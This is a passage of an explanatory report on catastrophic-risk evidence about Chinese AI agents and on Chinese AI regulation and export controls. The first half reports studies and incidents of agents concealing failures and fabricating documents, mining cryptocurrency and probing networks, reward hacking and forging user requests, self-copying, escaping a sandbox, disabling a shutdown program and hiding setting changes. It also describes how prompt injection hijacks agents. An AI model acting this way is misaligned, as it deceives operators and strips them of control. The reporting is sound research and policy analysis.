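The setting was highly artificial. The agents had no reputation to lose and faced no penalty for a promise they couldn't keep, and a session counted as deceptive if it contained a single exaggeration. The 88 percent figure therefore doesn't predict how often a Qwen agent would lie to the company using it. The scenario is still plausible, because Chinese government guidance from May 2026 lists bidding and tendering among the possible uses of agents.

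### Hiding a failed task

An agent that conceals its failures is a more ordinary problem, and probably a more important one for anyone supervising it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 simple office tasks, but broke the tool for reading files, removed the tool for downloading them or asked for documents that didn't exist. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie. In the worst cases, an agent wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real.

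Reuters presented the Chinese and American models as behaving alike, and every model did conceal some failures. But averaging the published results by country gives a clear gap:

| Problem and response | Six Chinese models | Five American models |
|---|---|---|
| File won't open, agent doesn't report it | 74% | 49% |
| File lacks the answer, agent doesn't report it | 83% | 69% |
| File won't open, agent secretly uses another | 68% | 37% |
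| No download tool, agent doesn't report the failure | 82% | 61% |
| Document doesn't exist, agent doesn't report it | 68% | 47% |
| Document doesn't exist, agent fabricates it | 55% | 32% |

These averages combine very different results within each country. When a file wouldn't open, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet concealed the failure in 70 percent of tasks, as often as DeepSeek V3.1 did. OpenAI's GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues think is probably because OpenAI had trained it against deception. GPT-5 also judged all the answers and had helped to write the tasks, which could have improved its results. Still, the gap between the averages appears in every row, and it is some of the best evidence that Chinese developers had done less about this problem by 2025.

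Much of the behaviour is fairly easy to prevent. When the instructions told agents not to guess and to report any problems, the concealment rate fell from 64 to 25 percent for a DeepSeek model, from 83 to 50 percent for Kimi-K2 and from 78 to 30 percent for Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The agents it tested made up a value, or an excuse for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, but they were honest when the system clearly told them that a tool had failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut dishonesty about tenfold. The agents' honesty after clear failure notices doesn't fit perfectly with the earlier study, where broken tools often returned error messages. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat a brief error message as a minor glitch, so the wording of the message may matter a lot.

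### Self-copying

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had copied itself to another computing environment. According to The Straits Times, nobody had told it to, but it had come across information that it was about to be replaced. The researchers controlled the environment throughout, and they ran similar experiments with American and French models.

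That model is now very old. In a July 2025 study, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested newer models and placed some in its yellow zone for self-replication, but those models are out of date too. Neither result is a good guide to what the models of late 2026 could do.

Copying files to a machine that researchers have prepared is also much easier than surviving outside a laboratory. A runaway agent would have to buy or steal computing power and avoid notice. The largest open models don't fit on a home computer, so a copy would need more powerful hardware, whose owner would probably notice that it was being used. But open weights remove one obstacle, because an agent running on an open model could simply download them, whereas one running on a closed model would first have to steal them from the developer.

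### Cryptocurrency mining in a training run

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the most striking case, which began outside any designed test. During the development of ROME, an Alibaba-linked programming agent, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

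The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured system, but the alerts recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the alert times with the agent's logs and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened its operators' control, and had diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Its task instructions didn't call for either action, and it didn't need them to complete the tasks.

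The matching logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence of why it acted that way. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, meaning roughly that the agent picked it up as a means to something else. But mining doesn't help to fix a program, and the agent had no obvious use for the money. It may have imitated something in its training data or acted on material in the code it was working on, but both explanations are guesses.

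The Straits Times reports that security systems detected and stopped the activity, and that there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside machine. The firewall worked, but the team needed repeated alerts before it understood that its own agent was responsible. The researchers then built training examples with hidden hazards and paired them with safe ways of completing the task.

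### DeepSeek's training system

Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. The check often can't detect whether the agent solved the problem or copied an answer it found. Training can therefore reinforce cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek described this problem in a paper on 23 September 2026, with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, among more than 130 authors. 金融界's *DeepSeek新论文介绍智能体训练评测沙箱平台DSec，披露智能体会通过非预期渠道获取答案* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that agents searched management files for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access, some agents tried to reach the protected files in another way that could damage their task or the infrastructure they shared with others. Reuters adds that agents also tried to forge user requests. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents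 are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) also describes agents exploiting loopholes during training.

This was DeepSeek's real production system, though the agents worked inside isolated environments, or sandboxes. The company's staff noticed the behaviour, tightened the controls and reduced the rewards for deception. They concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all deception and that their measures solved only part of the problem.

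The scale of DeepSeek's system makes misbehavior harder to find. The system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, according to 金融界. If, hypothetically, an agent misbehaved in only one sandbox in 100,000, DeepSeek would have 30 incidents a day to find.

Stan (2026) reports in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* that Z.ai disabled features of its coding tool after the tool sent users' code to overseas servers without their consent. This was a serious breach of privacy, but it may not be a case of an AI system acting against its operators' intentions, because it could have come from the way people designed the software rather than from an agent disregarding them.

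### Kimi K3 reaches the internet

In August 2026 an American company, Frontier Security, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox for cybersecurity tests. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that AISI, the British government's testing institute, had developed the sandbox. AISI may not have been running this test.

According to Moon's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (2026), a misconfigured sandbox let the model reach the internet. It used the connection to look up an answer and didn't hack anyone. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Frontier Security saw the incident as a sign of insufficient cyber controls. The coverage doesn't make clear who stopped the model, or whether it simply finished its task.

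This seems to conflict with Reuters's later conclusion that no Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Reuters may have left the case out because the testers had accidentally provided the opening, or because the model only fetched information and never moved itself anywhere. Either reason would be fair, but Kimi K3 did get past a boundary that was supposed to stop it. Frontier Security warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, which suggests that the sandbox was at least as much at fault as the model.

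### Disabling a shutdown program

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tests models independently, examined how a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, reacted to being shut down. The model had to solve a series of mathematical problems on a simulated computer. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model then received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a program to shut it down. It could allow the shutdown or alter the program.

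It disabled the shutdown program in 39 percent of these tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to about 2.6 percent.

The lower figure is the better measure of disobedience. In the other version, the model had instructions to solve the problems and only a warning about the shutdown, so it had to guess which mattered more to the user. According to Reuters, Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". A model could do this without any fear of being switched off. But an operator in a hurry may forget to say that shutdown is allowed, and a failure rate of 2.6 percent would be far too high for an emergency stop.

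The test took place in a simulation, so no one had to stop a real runaway system. Two of Fangcun's other findings are arguably more worrying. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions prohibited interfering with that program. In others, it changed settings to get around a restriction and later restored them, so an inspector who checked the computer only at the end could have missed the changes.

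### Obeying someone else's instructions

An agent can also act against its operator's intentions by following someone else's instructions. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise its email, and one message contains text telling the agent to send the company's passwords to a stranger. The agent receives the company's request and the email in much the same form, as text, and may follow the instructions in both. Researchers call this agent hijacking. The operator loses control of the agent even though the agent has no aim of its own.

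In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published the best-known comparison, which covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

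Very different rates of obedience can produce the same ratio. If the American agents had obeyed 1 percent of malicious instructions, the DeepSeek agents would have obeyed 12 percent. The American rate can't have been much above 8 percent, because 12 times 8 percent is 96 percent.

The figure is also more than a year old and applies to one company's models, so it shouldn't be used to describe "Chinese AI" in late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Fangcun, whose tests found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 safer than its predecessors in several respects but still liable to follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. That suggests DeepSeek hasn't solved the problem, though it doesn't show whether the gap with American models has narrowed.

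Hijacking matters for catastrophic risk because it lets an outsider use whatever access the agent has. An agent that can only summarise email might leak passwords, while one that helps run a power station could do far more damage.

### Shared methods or weaker testing?

One interpretation is that the developer's nationality has little to do with this behaviour. Developers in both China and the United States reward agents for finishing tasks, and their agents have learned to cut corners. Guo and colleagues blame general incentives to "finish the task", since they saw the same behaviour in many models. Developers also train models on each other's output. ROME, for example, learned partly from examples that Claude and Qwen models had produced. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 came from American companies.

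The other interpretation is that the same tendencies are more dangerous in China because developers there test less for them. The differences in concealment rates, the hijacking results and GPT-5's good performance on missing documents all support this. If training against deception works, companies that do less of it will release agents that deceive more often. Chinese developers disclose little about safety, so it is hard to know which of them train against deception.

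The evidence supports a combination of the two interpretations. Shared training methods explain why the behaviour appears everywhere, and each developer's precautions affect how often it appears. The effect of precautions is less certain, because the tender experiment did not find that Chinese models behaved worse and most of the direct comparisons use models from 2025. Chinese researchers have been fairly open about some of these problems. The ROME team and DeepSeek both publicly described their own agents' misconduct, although this record would not include incidents that companies or officials kept quiet.

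Greater capability could make the same habits much more harmful. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered cases like the American break-ins. If Chinese agents lag by the four to seven months that AISI estimates for hacking skills, they would reach the level of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because the OpenAI model involved was experimental and may have been ahead of anything on the market.

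## What does Chinese law require before a model is released?

A company must test a chatbot's answers and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public in mainland China. The tests mostly concern political and social content. As of early December 2026, no binding Chinese rule required developers to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would attach legal duties to the most powerful models, mainly concerning where the technology goes.

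### Registering a chatbot

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and registration. In practice, such services include almost every general-purpose chatbot.

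Technical requirements from February 2024 spell out the assessment. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot:

1. It samples its training data. If more than 5 percent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, it may not use that source.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot and checks the answers. At least 90 percent must be acceptable.
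3. It writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.
4. It sends the results, the questions and its list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the chatbot itself before passing the file to Beijing.

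The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Some of the questions the chatbot should answer are about China's history and political system, so it has to say something acceptable about them.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A national standard replaced the technical requirements in November 2025 and kept their list of 31 risks, which fall into five groups.

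| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, spreading false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
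| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

### What registration leaves out

The list of 31 risks doesn't include the risk that a model could carry out a cyberattack, guide someone through making a pathogen or resist being switched off. The only terrorism risk it lists is content that promotes terrorism. The 2024 requirements did instruct companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but they set no test for these abilities and no level of capability at which a company would have to stop.

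The pass marks would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or copyright violations, where each bad answer does limited harm, but a single useful answer could be enough for someone making a weapon. If a chatbot refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 14 wordings has a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer.

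The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore run a powerful new agent on its own servers for months without registering it. The crypto-mining by Alibaba's ROME agent happened during training, so registration would not have caught it.

It is less clear how far the measures apply when a company publishes weights on a foreign platform. The measures regulate services, and a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service. Developers still have a reason to register an open-weight model, because the 2024 requirements allowed Chinese companies to build their public chatbots only on registered models. But that affects the model's use inside China, and someone in another country can download the weights without dealing with the CAC.

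### The safety framework, from 2024 to 2026

Chinese regulators have discussed catastrophic risks in much more detail in non-binding documents. The most important of these is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a standards committee that the CAC supervises. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, already warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that humans might one day lose control of advanced systems.

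Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave the first authoritative Chinese account of the risks of open weights. It also suggested grading risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. Grading by intelligence comes close to a rule based on capability, though it has no legal force. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and turned to the risks from agents.

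Ideas from the framework can become requirements through technical standards. On 15 July 2026 the same committee published a draft standard that sets out the steps for classifying AI applications by security grade, according to *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026). Because the draft grades applications, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's chatbot could get different grades even if both ran on the same model.

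Government guidance from May 2026 covers the use of agents, and binding requirements may follow. China's national standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), has ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on the basic safety of agent applications. Most Chinese AI standards are only recommended, so a mandatory one would be a real change. But the notice only starts the drafting, so the agent standard doesn't bind companies yet.

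In early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that an official wanted security measures built in during development. Such measures could eventually close the gap left by the exemption for internal use, but the announcement, as reported, gives no details of what developers would have to test or when.

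Some proposals would go further. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law in 2023 that would require developers to get a licence for any kind of AI on a "negative list". The draft has no official status. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, a government draft on the ethics of AI research would make organisations register and report their activities on a national platform, with penalties for violations. Registering a project would not show that a model is safe to publish.

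### When something goes wrong

Chinese law is stricter about reporting incidents than about testing for them. Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report a cybersecurity incident above a set level of damage within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. If a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's systems and caused serious losses, these rules would probably apply, even though they weren't written for AI.

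They are much less likely to cover a near miss. An agent that tries to forge a user's request inside a sandbox, as DeepSeek's agents did, doesn't cause enough damage to reach the threshold. Such cases would still warn regulators about what a more capable agent might do outside the sandbox.

China's national emergency plan has also listed AI safety since February 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a basis for preparing a response, but it doesn't ensure that they will hear about a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

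### The export-control draft

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about how to limit transfers of advanced technology abroad. The consultation led to Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies that China has kept since 2001. Companies may not export the prohibited ones and need a licence to export the restricted ones.

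Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes them in more detail. The proposed prohibitions include:

- AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
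- models offered as services after training on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data
- high-performance agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems

Exporters would need a licence for technologies such as:

- AI that finds software flaws, above set benchmarks
- models offered as services after training on "important data", a less sensitive but much broader class
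- the core technology of very large or world-leading models
- agents above set thresholds for planning, using tools or working together
- some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips

The commerce ministry's explanation, which IT之家 reproduced, refers directly to catastrophic risks. It says that harmful groups could use malicious-code technology against critical systems and that AI must stay under human control. But the export-control list also protects Chinese companies from competitors. Cui Fan, a professor of trade, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating it stops others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on hacking are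 mainly for state security.

The draft has limits as a safety measure. It would prohibit the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions, but none of the AI items that Akin describes covers a model that could teach someone those techniques.

### Registration has already begun

Most of Announcement 48 was still a proposal in early December, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it appeared. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that were under way on 16 October. An exporter has to register if it:

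- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control
- does anything else the ministry later specifies

Exporters report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Its list does not include safety test results.

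ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a similar registration requirement, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be aimed at open-weight releases, where a developer makes the technology available to everyone without signing an agreement.

A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). If that is right, registration took less than a week, which suggests officials were not using it to delay releases.

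### Does a model also need "important data"?

The draft restricts the core technology of any model that uses at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities. This technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training.

Press accounts differ on whether the model must also have been trained on important data. The CAC defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the restrictions would cover models that were trained on important data and either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. On that reading, Moonshot could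 export a model of any size without a licence as long as the model wasn't trained on important data.

The lawyers read it differently, and their reading is more convincing. Akin lists models trained on important data separately from the core technology of large models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal call the size, computing and ranking tests alternatives, and ChinaTalk also says that exceeding any one of them is enough. A simplified version of the rule is

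restricted if C ≥ 10^26, or N ≥ 2 × 10^12, or R ≤ 10, or D

where C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters, R is the model's best global rank on a relevant measure, and D means that the developer trained it on important data and no exception applies.

The exceptions support this reading. The important-data rule doesn't apply if the important data was lawfully public. It also doesn't apply if such data made up at most 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets conditions such as taking safety measures and preventing the model from reproducing the data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these exceptions don't exempt a model from the other tests, so a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and no important data would still need a licence. This is the best reading of the draft, though the ministries could change the rules in the final text.

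### Which models would the draft cover?

No Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk, which relied on Epoch AI's estimates. The parameter threshold matters more, since ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a fifth.

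These models can be so large without passing the computing threshold because they use only a small part of their network for each word. A common rule of thumb for the number of training operations is

C ≈ 6 × A × T

where A is the number of parameters active at a time and T is the number of tokens in the training data. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would need only about 7 trillion.

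A parameter limit therefore covers Chinese models that a computing limit would miss, but it is a poor measure of danger. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, yet Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk also notes that developers could avoid the limit by keeping their models just below it.

The top-ten test could apply to GLM-5.3, but it is vague enough to apply to almost any successful model. The draft refers to public rankings by leading testing organisations and large platforms, but doesn't name any. These rankings can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, training efficiency or safety. If officials counted the marketplace OpenRouter as a large platform, the seven Chinese models in its top ten in August 2026 would all have met the test, however weak they were. A model could even need a licence because it ranked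 among the ten safest in the world.

The ranking applies at the time of export, so a model that needs a licence in January might not need one in June if newer models have overtaken it. That makes some sense for protecting a commercial lead but much less for preventing harm, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when ten others surpass it.

DeepSeek's registration suggests that companies already interpret the registration requirement broadly. None of its models had 2 trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because of the top-ten test or another item on the list. It may also have been preparing a larger model or just being careful.

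### Open weights and online access

Whether the proposed controls cover a model can depend on how foreign users get it. The following would apply to a restricted model, according to the commerce ministry's statement and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis.

| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
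| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| New release of open weights | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | Licence |

The ministry describes automatic licensing as approval more or less on filing. A developer would therefore be able to release a restricted model openly to the whole world with little delay, while selling the same weights privately to one foreign bank could require a full review. This is a sensible way to protect the open-source business that Chinese companies have built, but it is nearly the opposite of what would prevent misuse, because one bank is much easier to monitor than everyone who can download a file.

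Malicious-code technology is the main exception. Automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish prohibited technology. But it is unclear how a general-purpose model would be classified. GLM-5.3 can find software flaws, a capability that would be restricted above a certain level, and turn them into working attacks, which might be prohibited. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether the developer designed the technology mainly for a sensitive use. If so, a model that is very good at hacking could escape the prohibition because it was designed for general use.

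The exemption for technology already in the public domain also covers prohibited items. This seems hard to avoid, because published weights can't be recalled. But as ChinaTalk points out, it gives companies a reason to publish before the rules are final. So far, several companies have instead reduced their models' hacking skills.

The US government had already controlled access more tightly in one case. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

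### After 15 November

Public comments closed on 15 November 2026. Two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as routine and said that companies could still export most AI technology freely. It didn't say when the final catalogue would come out. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The new prohibitions and licensing requirements had therefore not taken effect, though the registration duty remained in force.

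Even a final catalogue would leave officials wide discretion. Currently, a company asks the provincial commerce department for approval before it signs a contract, then applies for the licence. An older law-firm note, Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, says that companies rarely apply for licences for restricted technologies, that officials decide case by case and that the public can't look up the results. Beijing added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, and the note describes the wording as broad enough to cover technology that many internet companies use, yet few of them seem to have applied. If AI developers treat the new items the same way, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the controls have changed anything.

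### Do officials check the wrong risks?

A Chinese company that releases a public AI service without registering it risks losing access to its home market, so it is misleading to call China's oversight of these services weak. American developers face no comparable check on what their chatbots say. Critics could still say that Chinese officials check for political content when they should be checking for weapons, and the 31 risks and the pass marks largely support that criticism.

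Some of this work also helps against misuse. A company that has built filters to block calls for separatism can use the same filters to block requests for help making nerve agents, and it already has staff who write test questions and look for ways around the safeguards. These benefits mostly disappear once someone downloads the weights.

Adding weapons to the list would fix only part of the problem. The CAC checks a model when it becomes a public service in China, but a model can escape during training, and attackers abroad can download one that the CAC never examined. To close these gaps, Chinese regulators would have to require tests earlier in development and before any release of weights, wherever the developer publishes them.

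### How quickly could Beijing require dangerous-capability tests?

More optimistically, China already vets every chatbot, so it could quickly make dangerous-capability tests compulsory. The technical requirements for chatbots went from draft to final version in under five months, and export registration took effect on the day the ministries announced it. Developers are used to sending files to regulators, and research groups such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have already tested models for several catastrophic risks.

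The number of models to test is also manageable. Testing hundreds of registered chatbots for help with biological weapons would be wasteful, since many run on the same few models. If officials tested only models with at least 2 trillion parameters, they would have had five to examine by November 2026. They would need to add smaller models with unusual skills, such as GLM-5.3, but the list would still be short. The export licence for open weights would be a natural place for the test, because the developer has to file with the ministry just before the release becomes irreversible. But the licence could then no longer be automatic, and Chinese companies would lose some of the speed that has helped them win users abroad.

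Doing the tests well would take longer. A provincial official can judge whether a chatbot's answer about Chinese history is acceptable, but not whether its advice would help someone grow a virus. Testers would also first need to remove the model's refusals, as an attacker would. As of June 2025, China had no government institute for this kind of testing.

Cyber tests would be the easiest to introduce because benchmarks and simulated networks already exist and are cheap to run. Beijing could probably require useful cyber tests within a year if it wanted to. The biological tests that matter more would take longer to get right, because trials with real people can take months.

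## Does China's political system make a catastrophe more or less likely?

China's leaders can stop a dangerous AI product faster than most governments could, but they may be slower to hear about the danger. As of early December 2026, they had made little visible use of this power against catastrophic risks, so the political system probably made a catastrophe more likely overall. This judgement is tentative because the best evidence that the system raises the risk comes from epidemics and famines, and much of the evidence that it lowers the risk comes from speeches.

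### The Chernobyl argument

The best-known argument that China's political system makes a catastrophe more likely is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023 by Drexel and Kelley (2023), who both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article begins with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, a flawed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes caused the worst nuclear disaster of the era, and the Soviet authorities then bungled the response. Drexel and Kelley expect AI accidents to be most dangerous in China for similar reasons.

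An invented example illustrates Drexel and Kelley's argument. Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, so a provincial power company installs an AI system before its engineers are ready. The system makes alarming errors, but the official in charge fears for his career and doesn't report them. Eventually the system causes a long blackout. Censors keep the details out of the news, so the public never demands better safety and another province installs the same system. Drexel and Kelley call this failure to learn "disaster amnesia".

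They support each part of the argument with precedents. The figures here are theirs.

| Precedent | What happened | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | About 30 million people starved after forced collectivisation, while officials hid early signs of famine | Haste, hidden bad news |
| Contaminated blood, 1990s | At least a million people contracted HIV while local officials suppressed reports | Hidden bad news |
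| Rocket crash, 1996 | A rocket hit a town during a rush into commercial satellite launches | Haste |
| SARS, 2002 | The government covered up the outbreak for about four months | Hidden bad news |
| Poisoned infant formula, 2008, and Wenzhou train crash, 2011 | Officials promised reforms that had limited effect | Poor learning |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | The scientist He Jiankui secretly altered human embryos | Haste for prestige |
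| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Seven million people left Wuhan before China acknowledged the risk of human-to-human transmission | Hidden bad news, poor learning |

Drexel and Kelley also cite surveys in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published by the newsletter China-Russia Report, Kelley said that optimism isn't the same as recklessness and that she was more worried about its causes, including a loose safety culture and the suppression of bad news.

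In 2023, Drexel and Kelley argued that even if Chinese models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, Chinese developers could copy or steal foreign models, adapt them and remove their safety features. That argument looks stronger now that Chinese models lag by only a few months in hacking skills, although Chinese developers closed much of the gap through their own training methods.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's article among the arms-race arguments that people use to justify abandoning established safety standards. Anyone who uses it that way is misusing it, because Drexel and Kelley wrote that the United States also faced a high risk of damaging failures and should strengthen its own safety work.

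### A state that can compel any company

Daniel Remler, who also works at CNAS, adds an argument about deliberate use in *Red Lines* (2026). He argues that the Communist Party tolerates no independent centre of power and treats AI as an instrument of military strength, political control and economic influence. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to help with intelligence work. The party also tries to make commercial breakthroughs available to the army through "military-civil fusion". Remler admits that practical obstacles slow this, but he says no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a request from the party.

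The state may also be gaining influence as an owner. A contributor to Asia Society's account of the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai wrote that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned and that central and local governments were seeking shares in AI start-ups. Companies planning to expand abroad often resisted, because foreign customers and governments may distrust a firm with state shareholders.

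A Chinese company can do little to check the state. If Moonshot's engineers thought a model was too unreliable to interpret missile warnings, they could advise against using it, but they would struggle to keep it from the army. The state's power over companies would also let Beijing order Moonshot to withhold a dangerous model. That power therefore raises the risk of catastrophe only if the people giving the orders are reckless or badly informed, as they could be if subordinates hide bad news from them.

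Much of Remler's report concerns censorship, espionage and foreign dependence on Chinese technology, which can do great harm without making mass death more likely. He leaves uncontrolled AI behaviour mostly to other researchers, because it may not be unique to Chinese systems.

### Rewards for fast adoption

Local officials have their own reasons to adopt AI quickly. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through government and the economy. According to Asia Society, the party assesses regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. None of these directly measures whether officials use AI safely, though a serious accident would presumably hurt their record on stability.

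The spread of OpenClaw in March 2026 illustrates the effect these incentives can have. OpenClaw, an open-source agent from an Austrian developer, can operate a person's computer while they are away. *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* (Baptista, 9 March 2026) reported that several local governments were trying to build an industry around the agent even as regulators warned about its access to personal data.

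Shenzhen's Longgang district had announced its plan two days earlier. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counts six districts that published draft subsidies within a single week, with support of up to 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) per recipient. The details varied:

- Longgang offered companies up to 2 million yuan a year to buy or build OpenClaw agents, and prizes of up to 1 million for the best uses, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.
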